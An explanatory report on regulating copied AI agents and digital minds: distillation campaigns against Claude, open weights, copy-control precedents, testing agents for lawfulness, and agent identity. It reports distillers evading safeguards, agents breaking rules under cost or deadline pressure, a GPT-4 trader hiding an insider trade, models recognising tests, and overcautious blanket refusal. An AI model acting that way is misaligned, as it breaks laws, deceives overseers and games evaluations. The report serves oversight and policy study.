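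A licence that limits a chip's work is also a poor way to count minds. An allowance that covers 100 copies at full speed would also cover 200 at half speed, and a paused copy uses none of it. If the law limits the number of voters, the 200 copies would violate it even though the chip has done only the permitted amount of work. Enforcing that limit would require a count of running instances. Only the software that schedules the instances has that count, because many instances share one set of parameters in memory. A workable licence would therefore combine weights that only named chips can decrypt, scheduling software that the chips can certify, and a sealed record of every instance started.

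### Imitating a mind from its answers

Distillation is an ordinary way to make cheap models. A developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a smaller "student" on the answers. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, and several American companies have complained of it since early 2025. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

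Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to it |
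|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These counts come from Anthropic, the accuser, and leave out anything it didn't detect. Lawfare describes an earlier letter to lawmakers that gave a figure of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. The later figure covers a longer, partly overlapping period, so the two can't be added.

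Individual requests look harmless. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, which a busy programmer's agent might also send. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and thousands of variations on one prompt. It also used request metadata to trace some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

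Detecting and banning accounts has not stopped the copying. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. MiniMax switched to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic also tried to make the answers less useful by hiding the model's raw reasoning and returning only a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. In the clearest success, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards spoiled the results, but it then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's system.

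In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar measures. They also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on those answers learns less. A customer whom the detector flags by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

The harder problem for a law on copying is defining what the distiller has made. The student has different weights from the teacher, so it would count as a new mind in a register of fingerprints. It may have the teacher's skills and manner but none of the memories that never came up in conversation. An imitation of an emulated lawyer could take her clients without being her in any sense she would recognise. Distillation would be a legal way around a law that forbids only exact copies, but extending the law to close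 imitations would require somebody to decide how much resemblance to allow.

### Why nobody can take back open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, repair it or refuse a customer. If it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over the downloaded copies. Anyone who downloads the weights can use them indefinitely without contacting the developer and pass on perfect copies. The developer can withdraw the licence, but it can enforce this only against people it can find and sue. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and publish the result.

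A developer can lose control of a model's weights even when it releases them only to selected users. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests failed to remove all the copies.

Open release also makes distillation permanent. The American agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train the open-weight Kimi K3. If that is right, no action against Moonshot could return the skills to Anthropic's control. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to catch a problem, and few developers take much advantage of it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights. Of 37 model families released between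 2025 and April 2026, one satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

Publishing a conscious mind would be worse than publishing a tool. Everyone who downloaded it could start it, reset it and mistreat it, and the mind could never reach all of them to withdraw its consent.

### A person who carries her own lock

Cryptography might protect a digital person even from the owner of the hardware. At every moment the person has a state S, which contains her memories and current thoughts, and a program C that advances her by one step:

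(next state, output) = C(state, input).

One proposal would wrap C in a controller that contains a secret key. The owner's disk would hold only an encrypted and signed file of the state S. To run the person, the owner gives the controller this file and an input. The controller checks the signature, decrypts the state, computes one step, and returns the new state encrypted and signed. If the owner changes a single byte of the file, the signature check fails and the controller runs nothing. The person would also control a private virtual home, where she could ignore messages or pause herself.

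The key has to stay hidden even though the owner has the controller's code. This requires a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two equally long programs do the same thing, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

With the protections described so far, the owner can't read or edit the person but can still copy the encrypted file, run it twice or restore last week's version. To prevent this, the proposal adds a small tamper-resistant device with its own key and a counter. The device signs each input together with the next number and never uses a number twice. The controller accepts only the next number in its own sequence. If the owner restores a version whose next input is number 101 after the device has reached 500, the device will sign only number 501, so the old version can only repeat its past. A person who wants a second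 copy of herself can authorise one by naming a second device. With large quantum computers, a secret that physics prevents anyone from copying might eventually replace the device, but the details of that version remain unproven.

By a rough estimate, obfuscating a whole program would currently slow it down by a factor of ten billion. The electricity for one instance of a large model costs $360 a year, as calculated earlier, so obfuscating it would raise that to $3.6 trillion. A cheaper design would obfuscate only a small controller and use lighter encryption for the rest. Guesses for its eventual slowdown range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10,000. The electricity would then cost between $720 a year, which most digital people could afford, and $3.6 million a year, which almost none could.

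Even a perfect lock would not fully protect a digital person. Her owner could still delete her or leave her paused forever, and backups would help little because the lock stops them from running on any new input. The lock also has no effect on copies made before it was installed. An adversary could persuade her to reveal her own code, or train an imitation on what she says. The lock would also keep out inspectors, so Shulman's police officers, whom the government tests by copying and resetting them, could not have one, and a court could not question an archived copy of a locked suspect. A state that wanted to protect some digital people this way and inspect others would have to decide who gets a lock.

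### Printing presses

English law once tried to control copying by controlling the printing press. A royal charter of 1557 confined printing largely to members of the Stationers' Company, a London guild, and let the guild search for illegal presses. A decree of 1637 allowed only 20 master printers and four type founders. Carpenters and smiths who built a press had to tell the guild who had ordered it.

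The system worked fairly well for long periods, because presses were few, heavy and noisy, and because the guild had a reason to police a monopoly it profited from. It never stopped every forbidden book. In 1588 and 1589 Puritan critics of the bishops moved a secret press from house to house for months before officials seized it, and other forbidden books came in from the Netherlands. The larger failures were political. In 1641 Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that had issued the decrees, and the number of titles published each year soon rose to several times its former level. Parliament restored licensing in 1662 but let it lapse for good in 1695, largely because of complaints about the guild's monopoly, the searches and the delays to trade.

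### DVDs, game consoles and streaming

In *The Future of Copyright*, Fleischer points out that copyright originally regulated only the printing press. Fleischer, a co-founder of a Swedish group that opposes restrictive copyright law, argues that this approach broke down with computers, because using a digital file means copying it. One reply to Fleischer attributed the change to cost. Before the Second World War, only large organisations could afford efficient copying equipment, so in practice the law had to deal only with businesses.

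Film studios tried to restore control by encrypting DVDs, which went on sale in 1996, and giving each licensed manufacturer of players keys to unlock them. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software player that had protected it badly, and a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, published a program that unlocked the discs. The encryption was weak anyway. American law already banned such tools, but they were soon widely available. One manufacturer's carelessness was enough to defeat the system, because an unlocked film plays on any computer.

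Game consoles have done better, though some have failed badly. Sony's PlayStation 3 resisted for about four years, until hackers discovered that Sony had reused a number that should have been random, which let them calculate its secret signing key. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Nvidia chip in Nintendo's Switch. Nintendo could fix new consoles but not the millions it had already sold. Microsoft's Xbox One, on sale from 2013, largely held out against piracy for more than a decade. Microsoft designed it on the assumption that the owner was the attacker, and also let hobbyists run their own programs legally, which gave skilled people less reason to break in. Console makers also have an advantage over film studios, because a pirated game still needs a console, and the maker can ban a modified one from its online services.

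Cheap, legal streaming did more to limit music piracy than copy protection did. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell for most of the 15 years after 1999, then grew every year from 2015 to 2024, mainly because of streaming. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated in 2015 that Spotify displaced both piracy and paid downloads. Record companies had meanwhile dropped copy protection from most downloads, and people could still copy songs, but a monthly subscription was easier.

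### Banknotes

Many colour photocopiers will not copy a banknote. They detect a pattern of small rings that central banks print on their notes. Since the early 2000s, Adobe Photoshop and some other programs have contained a separate detector supplied by the central banks. The companies cooperated with little resistance because there are few of them, the detector costs them little, and almost no honest customer needs to copy banknotes.

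The detector stops little besides casual copying. Some free image editors don't include it, and in 2014 the US Secret Service said that about 60% of the counterfeit money it had recently recovered was made with inkjet and laser printers. But a forger also has to get the note past a shopkeeper or a bank's sorting machine. In 2024 the European Central Bank counted about 18 counterfeits for every million genuine notes, and the watermarks, holograms and other features that recipients check are probably much of the reason the rate is so low.

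### Seeds that copy themselves

Soybeans, like digital minds, can make more of themselves. Monsanto sold soybeans that survive its weedkiller, on condition that farmers did not replant the harvest. Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, bought cheap mixed beans from a grain elevator, planted them, sprayed the field and saved seed from the survivors. He did this for eight seasons.

In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Vernon Bowman, a farmer who had grown new crops from Monsanto's patented soybeans without permission. Buying a patented article normally entitles the buyer to use or resell it, but not to make new ones. Bowman argued that the beans had copied themselves. The court called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and replied that Bowman had planted, sprayed and harvested them. It left open cases where an article copies itself outside the buyer's control,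 or where copying is an incidental step in using it for something else. The ruling would therefore not settle the case of an AI agent that starts new instances on its own initiative.

American farmers mostly complied. They were easy to identify, their large fields were in plain view, and a simple test could detect the gene. Monsanto says it sued about 145 of them in the years after 1997, out of more than 250,000 customers. But in Argentina, Monsanto had no patent on the beans, and farmers saved and traded the seed freely. Smugglers took it into Brazil, where the company eventually collected its fee when farmers delivered their harvest, since nearly all of it passed through a limited number of grain buyers.

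Breeders can also prevent copying by technical means. In 1998 an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make plants whose seeds would not germinate. Critics objected that poor farmers depend on saved seed. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell such seeds, countries meeting under the UN biodiversity convention recommended against field trials in 2000, and nobody has brought them to market. Yet farmers had for decades accepted a similar limit with hybrid maize, which loses much of its yield if replanted. They buy new seed every year because the better harvest is worth the price, whereas sterile seed offered most of them nothing in return.

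### Which conditions digital minds meet

| Precedent | Few machines or makers | Check built into each machine | Cheap legal alternative | Seller or user easy to identify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English presses | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Worked while the state was strong |
| DVDs | No | Yes, but weak | Only later | No | Failed within three years |
| Xbox One | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, when online | Held for over a decade |
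| Music streaming | No | No longer needed | Yes | Yes | Made piracy less attractive |
| Banknotes | Yes | Mostly | Not needed | When the forger spends the note | Stopped casual copying |
| Patented soybeans in the US | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly worked |

No single condition explains the successes. Copy control failed for DVDs even though the players had a built-in check, and it worked fairly well for American soybeans, which had none. The failures have more in common. A single break or leak gave everyone an unrestricted copy, and the people who used it were too numerous and too well hidden to pursue.

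Few companies make machines that can run data-centre-sized digital minds, just as few made presses, but a mind that fits on a gaming card could run on machines from many makers. Chip makers could build a check into new hardware, but chips already sold would remain unrestricted, like the early Switch consoles. Attackers would also have more to gain than people who break a console's lock, who save only the price of some games. If sixteen chips run 50 hidden workers who each earn $10,000 a year, breaking the chips' lock is worth $500,000 a year, enough to pay for a well-equipped laboratory.

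Cheap legal access should deter ordinary theft, since few companies would steal a model that they can rent by the hour. But it wouldn't deter a kidnapper who wants secrets, or a customer the seller refuses to serve. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the distillers there bought access from resellers with networks of fake accounts. A legal limit on the number of copies would make matters worse by raising the reward for hidden labour, as Hanson warned.

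Sellers are easy to identify when they deal in bulk. Someone who offers the work of 10,000 programmers has to explain where those programmers are, much as Brazilian farmers had to bring their beans to a buyer. Small operations are harder to identify, because 50 hidden workers could sell small jobs online under 50 names.

Unlike a leaked film, which people can watch for free, a leaked digital mind needs chips and electricity for every hour it runs. A regulator can therefore still limit how many copies run at once after a leak, provided the copies are large enough to need hardware that someone can find.

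The three kinds of copying also differ in who will help enforce the rules. Developers lose money when thieves take their weights or competitors imitate their models, so they pay for much of the enforcement themselves, as the Stationers did. An owner who runs too many copies is usually a customer of the chip maker and the compute provider, so they have little reason to report the extra copies unless the law makes them liable.

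## Can tests show whether the copies will obey the law?

Before letting its booking agents deal with real airlines, the travel company could have tested one of them on a simulated airline, where it faced a high fare and could see somebody else's password. If that agent used the password, the other 999 would probably have done the same, because they all start from the same saved state. Shulman wanted to vet emulated police officers this way. A regulator could refuse to license any AI agent or digital mind until its copies had passed such tests. Agents that reliably refuse to break the law would need much less monitoring.

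### What copying adds to a test

Repeating a scene with one detail changed can show what causes a violation. Suppose the agent uses the password after its manager complains about costs, but not in an otherwise identical scene without the complaint. If repeated runs rule out chance, the complaint caused the violation. Psychologists who study people have to compare different subjects and hope the groups are alike.

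Rewinding also makes tests more realistic. The tester can restart an agent from a state saved on an ordinary working day, replay the real messages it received, and add a single temptation to break the law partway through.

Testers can also look inside the agent. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and anyone with the weights can record every number the model computes, though understanding those numbers is harder. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading researchers hope eventually to prove that a model will not deliberately misbehave in certain ways. For now, testers must rely mostly on what the agent does and writes.

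### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no violations. If the agent's true violation rate is v, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − v)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives v ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If 10,000 trials produce no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.03%. That would be an excellent record for one employee, but a million copies each doing 100 tasks a day could still commit up to 30,000 violations daily.

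| Clean trials | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

A million copies could run 300 million trials in three days, which is more thorough testing than anyone could do on a human profession. At the $360 of electricity per instance per year calculated earlier, the trials would cost about $3 million, plus the use of the chips.

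The harder requirement is that the trials be independent and resemble the work the agents will actually do. Identical copies given the same situation and the same random numbers should do the same thing, so 10,000 such runs count as one trial. Testers therefore need a huge variety of situations, and they will not think of everything. If one real task in 1,000 is of a type they left out, and the agent breaks the law in half of those, a million copies each doing 100 tasks a day will commit 50,000 violations a day, even if the agent passed every test.

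Developers can also keep trying until they pass. A model that breaks the law in 0.03% of tasks has about a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a violation. If a developer trains 20 such models separately and submits them all, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The regulator would have to count failed submissions too, and keep some of the tests secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

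### One fault in every copy

If a million human clerks each have a one in 10,000 chance of giving in to a particular temptation, about 100 of them will give in, and the police can probably cope. If the million clerks are instead copies of one clerk, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that this clerk has the weakness, the average number of offenders is still 100, but the actual number is almost certainly zero and could be a million.

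A fault that every copy shares is easier to find, because testing one copy tests them all. It is also easier to repair, since the developer can correct the saved state and replace every copy. But if testers miss the fault, all the copies may fail at once, perhaps because an airline has redesigned its website in a way that no test covered.

The repaired version is a new model and needs new tests, as does any version that a customer has trained further. Ansari warns that such training can remove the safeguards inside a model, although controls outside it may survive. A certificate should therefore identify one exact file by its fingerprint.

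### Agents designed to refuse unlawful orders

A certificate also has to specify what the agent must do to pass. The legal scholars O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan and their co-authors propose "law-following AI", meaning agents that serve their user loyally but refuse unlawful orders and do not use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its user. Like the offender in Becker's model, the henchman obeys only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, whereas a law-following agent would obey even when nobody could catch it.

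*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) focuses mainly on governments, and argues that they should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it official power. Officials and agencies often have immunity from lawsuits, so the threat of damages deters them only weakly. Human officials may still refuse an illegal order because they fear prison or disgrace, or because they think it is wrong, but an agent may have none of these reasons. The longer article suggests requiring a minimum score on a test. Its proposal for private companies is more tentative: they might only have to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

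Under the proposal, an agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily rights. O'Keefe and colleagues reject the reply that an agent is merely a tool. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they argue, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and pull in its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares the status of a legal actor to that of Spain's entities without legal personality.

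Many offences also require a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, which an AI may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts cannot see into human minds either, so they infer intent from evidence. For an agent, that evidence could include its instructions, the information it received and its written reasoning. Legislators could also drop the state-of-mind requirement for agents. A false statement made to obtain someone's property would then be a violation whether or not the agent "knew" it was false.

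Developers could instead give agents their own moral values, and many already do. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about it. A critic of *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an earlier forum post by O'Keefe, objected that an agent that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The answer was that most people would still rather live among agents that take the law seriously than among agents that ignore it in pursuit of their objectives.

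### Deciding what the law requires

Lawyers and programmers have long tried to turn statutes into code that a computer can apply directly. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into a formal language. Three of the translations ran without trouble and looked right but contained the wrong rule, and two of those imposed a duty on the wrong people. Current models are far better at programming than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but even rare mistranslations of this kind are dangerous because the agent will follow the wrong rule exactly as written.

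O'Keefe and colleagues would skip the translation and let agents read the law in English, but English can be ambiguous. Wiles cites a case in which drivers for a Maine dairy won an appeal over overtime pay because the statute lacked a comma, and the dairy settled for $5 million. An agent running the dairy's payroll would have had to decide what to pay the drivers before any court had ruled.

One solution is for the agent to predict what a court would decide. American federal judges already do this when they predict how a state's highest court would rule. The agent's prediction would have to leave out the chance of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these makes an act lawful. Prediction is less helpful for rules that bind the government but rarely reach a court.

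Court rulings could also create a fault that every agent shares. If a single district judge could change how all law-following agents interpret a statute, one eccentric ruling would take effect everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

All this makes the tests harder to mark. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that legal tests depend on the country, that judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions, and that test questions can leak into training data. Testers can be confident that using a stolen password is illegal, but they would have had no agreed answer on the dairy's overtime.

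### Objections to law-following AI

Some workshop participants worried about perfect enforcement. People resent it even for laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators may have written some rules without expecting anyone to apply them to every case. O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey constitutional law and the core of criminal and tort law, and would let them take some legal risk rather than require perfect obedience to every law. This is sensible, but the regulator must then decide which violations should make an agent fail the test and which it can overlook.

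An agent can also pass a test for lawbreaking by refusing nearly everything. It might refuse unfairly, for instance by denying a man a request it would grant a woman because it has learned that men commit more violent crime. A fair test would need to include many lawful requests and compare how the agent treats the different people who make them.

Others feared that duties for agents would distract from the companies that build them. The article proposes those duties in addition to any that developers and users have. Who should pay when an agent breaks the law is a separate question.

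Imposing duties without rights also raised doubts. A fair trial might require giving the agent a lawyer and an appeal, and the workshop report accepts that agents may need some such rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slavery is the main historical example of people having legal duties but no rights, and they do not regard it as a model. Their proposal leaves open whether AIs deserve protection for their own sake. It would be very hard to defend imposing duties without rights on an emulation of a human being.

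Hernandez Delgado objects that research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that agents will not follow the law by default and that present training methods often fail, and the experiments so far support these views.

### Do current agents obey rules?

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company's chat system. Most were open-weight models that a company might run itself, rather than the strongest available. The company wanted toner cartridges, and an environmental regulation required the supplier to have a certificate. Certified suppliers charged at least $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. The most obedient model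 complied 89.5% of the time and the least obedient 43.5%, averaged over several wordings of the rule and levels of enforcement.

When the instructions stated the rule as a firm requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. When they also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still obeyed every time, but the compliance rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit likely.

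Breaking the rule made financial sense under Becker's condition, because it saved $2,400 and a fine of the same size could deter the company only if it was certain to pay. But the condition does not explain why the model obeyed when it had not been told of any fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. They advise companies to leave penalties out of instructions to models that react this way, but this will not help much if the agent can look up the penalty in the statute.

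A deadline reduced compliance the most. When the rule had neutral wording, the fine was small and an employee said the purchase was urgent, no model obeyed more than 9% of the time. An extra instruction to follow all laws, whatever the user asked, restored only one model to 100% compliance. The twelve models came from eleven developers, so buying agents from several suppliers would not have protected a company from this fault.

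Evidence of enforcement made some models much more likely to comply. Compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8% to 92% when the researchers mentioned that another company had received a fine.

People break rules too. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked eleven models and 176 people to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half the pictures were free to use, and half belonged to a commercial library.

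| Instruction | People who chose a protected picture | Models that did |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 33–40% | 38–50% |
| Respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–25% |
| Don't worry about licences | 46–50% | 20–38% (closed models), 52–67% (open-weight models) |

Without a reminder, models were only slightly worse than people at avoiding infringement. People nearly stopped infringing when reminded, but the models did not. The closed models became more careful even when the user told them to ignore licences, perhaps because the instruction brought up copyright. In about 45% of the 100 violations that Hui and colleagues examined, the agent had never opened the file's copyright notice, so a test for bad intentions alone would have missed them.

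*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested agents on harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, in six areas of European law. Giving the agents the text of the regulation improved compliance but did not ensure it.

Hui and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But an agent that obeys 89.5% of the time would almost certainly disobey at least once in the first hundred of our 10,000 trials, so the statistical bound matters only once agents obey far more reliably.

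### Models that recognise a test

As agents improve, it may become harder to tell why they pass tests. An agent that behaves well only because it recognises a test gets the same scores as one that always behaves well. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat so that agents would be less likely to recognise it as a test.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 100 of 10,000 trials would then provide evidence of how it behaves at work. If all 100 are clean, the upper bound on its violation rate is 3%, and a million copies could commit up to 3 million violations a day, compared with 30,000 if all 10,000 trials had been informative. Making the trials harder to distinguish from real work, for instance by replaying recorded working days, would help much more than running more trials of the same kind.

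The model's written reasoning could show whether it suspects a test or is planning a violation. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations and found that in 96% of them the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning. An auditor could easily pick these out. In the other 4%, the reasoning contained no hint of the rule, and some of the most obedient models had the highest share of silent violations.

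A model's written reasoning may also leave out important thoughts. O'Keefe and colleagues caution that it is unclear how accurately this reasoning reflects the model's thinking, so the absence of guilty thoughts from the record does not prove the model innocent. In an earlier experiment that Okamoto and colleagues cite, GPT-4 played a stock trader, made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager, and hid its reasons when it reported back.

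If a regulator failed every model whose written reasoning mentions breaking the law, developers would have a reason to train the mentions away, even if the violations continued, and inspectors could lose one of their best sources of evidence. It would be safer to use written reasoning to find problems, and to pass or fail models based on what they do.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car makers have already sold products that behaved differently when tested. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from steering, speed and other readings. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

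The official laboratory test never exposed Volkswagen's deception, however often regulators repeated it. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory emitted many times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found their emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 diesels.

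Because the cars shared the same software, the fault was hidden in all of them, but testing a few was enough to expose the whole fleet. Researchers later found the test-recognising rules in the engine software. An inspector could not expect to find such a rule written out in a neural network, where the same behaviour could depend on billions of numbers. Tests in real use would therefore be even more important for AI agents than road tests were for cars.

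Inspectors could run the equivalent of a road test by checking what agents do in their real jobs, without telling them which tasks will be examined. Since 2017 the European Union has required on-road measurements as well as laboratory tests for new types of car, and a regulator could likewise make an agent's licence depend on random checks after its release. The engineers in West Virginia could attach their own instruments to the exhaust pipe, but an inspector of AI agents would usually depend on the owner's logs, and the owner could omit violations from them.

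## Who answers for what an AI agent does?

Suppose one of the travel company's thousand booking agents finds a stranger's credit card number in an old email and uses it to buy 40 airline tickets. The agents had passed their tests, and the purchase was clearly illegal. An investigator has to work backwards from the airline's sales records to an account, a company, an instance and a model, and can lose the trail at any step.

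### From the airline's website to the developer

The airline sees an order, some passenger names, a network address and the name the browser reports. These details may not reveal that software placed the order, because an agent can use an ordinary browser. Companies have trouble telling the difference even on their own systems. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish what their AI agents did from what people did.

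If the agent runs in a rented data centre, the network address leads to the compute provider, whose billing records and customer checks may identify the travel company. If it runs on somebody's laptop, the address leads to that person's home. ComplexDiscovery points out that the records may then be spread across the user's device, the user's account, and the systems of an AI company that never contacted the airline.

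Once investigators reach the travel company, they need to know which instance placed the order. Its messages would show whether a manager told it to cut costs by any means, whether an outsider planted the card number for it to find, or whether it acted unprompted. Without a log, investigators can't tell which of a thousand identical instances placed the order, and the company erased all of them that evening.

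The last step leads to the model, but its developer may be able to show that the version it released would never have used the card. A third party may have trained the model further before the deployer used it, and Ansari treats that role as a separate source of risk. Ansari also considers deployers who lie about which model they are running.

If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, investigators complete the whole trail in 41% of cases (0.8⁴), about the attribution rate assumed for the travel company at the start. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, the overall rate would double to 81%, and by Becker's condition the fine could be half as large.

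### Names, signatures and logs

Most proposals would have the agent carry proof of who sent it. The travel company creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in a registry under its legal name. Each morning it gives every new instance its own key and signs a short statement, for example that the holder of key 417 may spend up to $2,000 on flights until 6 p.m. The agent attaches this statement to its order and signs the order with its own key. The airline checks both signatures, looks up the company in the registry, and makes sure nobody has cancelled the key.

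But if the key is part of an agent's saved state, every instance started from that state has the same key, and a signature cannot show which instance placed the order. Each instance therefore has to receive its own key after it starts, from a system that keeps count. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes short-lived identities tied to a signature of the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation. A stolen key is useless once it expires.

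Agents may also delegate work to other agents. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth, the usual method for letting one program act on a user's behalf, can handle a single delegation but does not fully cover agent A delegating to agent B, which then calls on agent C. A chain of signed statements could cover this case if nobody can pass on more authority than they received. For example, if B may spend $500, it can't authorise C to spend more.

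A log then has to record what each instance received and did. To make later changes detectable, the company can include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one and deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider every hour. This does not detect events the company never logged. Logs are also easier to audit if they include the reasons for actions. In a demonstration by Wiles, an AI guard dog's software produced a formal justification for its actions.

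These measures don't guarantee that a purchase is honest. The agent with the stranger's card could still present a genuine authorisation to buy flights, but the airline would know whom to sue and could ask the registry to cancel the company's keys.

### What was in place by late 2026

Payment companies and AI developers have voluntarily adopted parts of this system. In 2025 OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests so that sites could recognise them. Google, Visa and Mastercard introduced systems for purchases by agents the same year, and Google's includes signed "mandates" that record what the customer authorised. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia released a platform in September 2026 that controls agents' identity and authority and offers optional hardware monitoring. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026)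 reports that GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide register of companies, and the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for signing in without passwords, are also working on verification and human approval for agents.

Governments have moved more slowly. The American standards agency NIST holds that agents need unique identifiers and credentials bound to whoever operates them. But in February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, was still asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware. NIST followed up in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents is not binding, though it often influences supervisors and government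 purchasing.

The American government also has no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires people to be told when they are dealing with an AI, but this does not help an airline whose customers deal only with its website.

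### Amazon and the agents that gave no name

The best-known dispute about unidentified agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can buy things for its user. In October 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome and identify its agents. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has the customer's permissions. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal hacking law) and its California equivalent.

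On 9 March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon accounts and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected there, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court put the order on hold and on 4 August threw it out.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Comet browser, running on the shopper's own machine, loads the page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the judges held that the shopper had accessed Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person".

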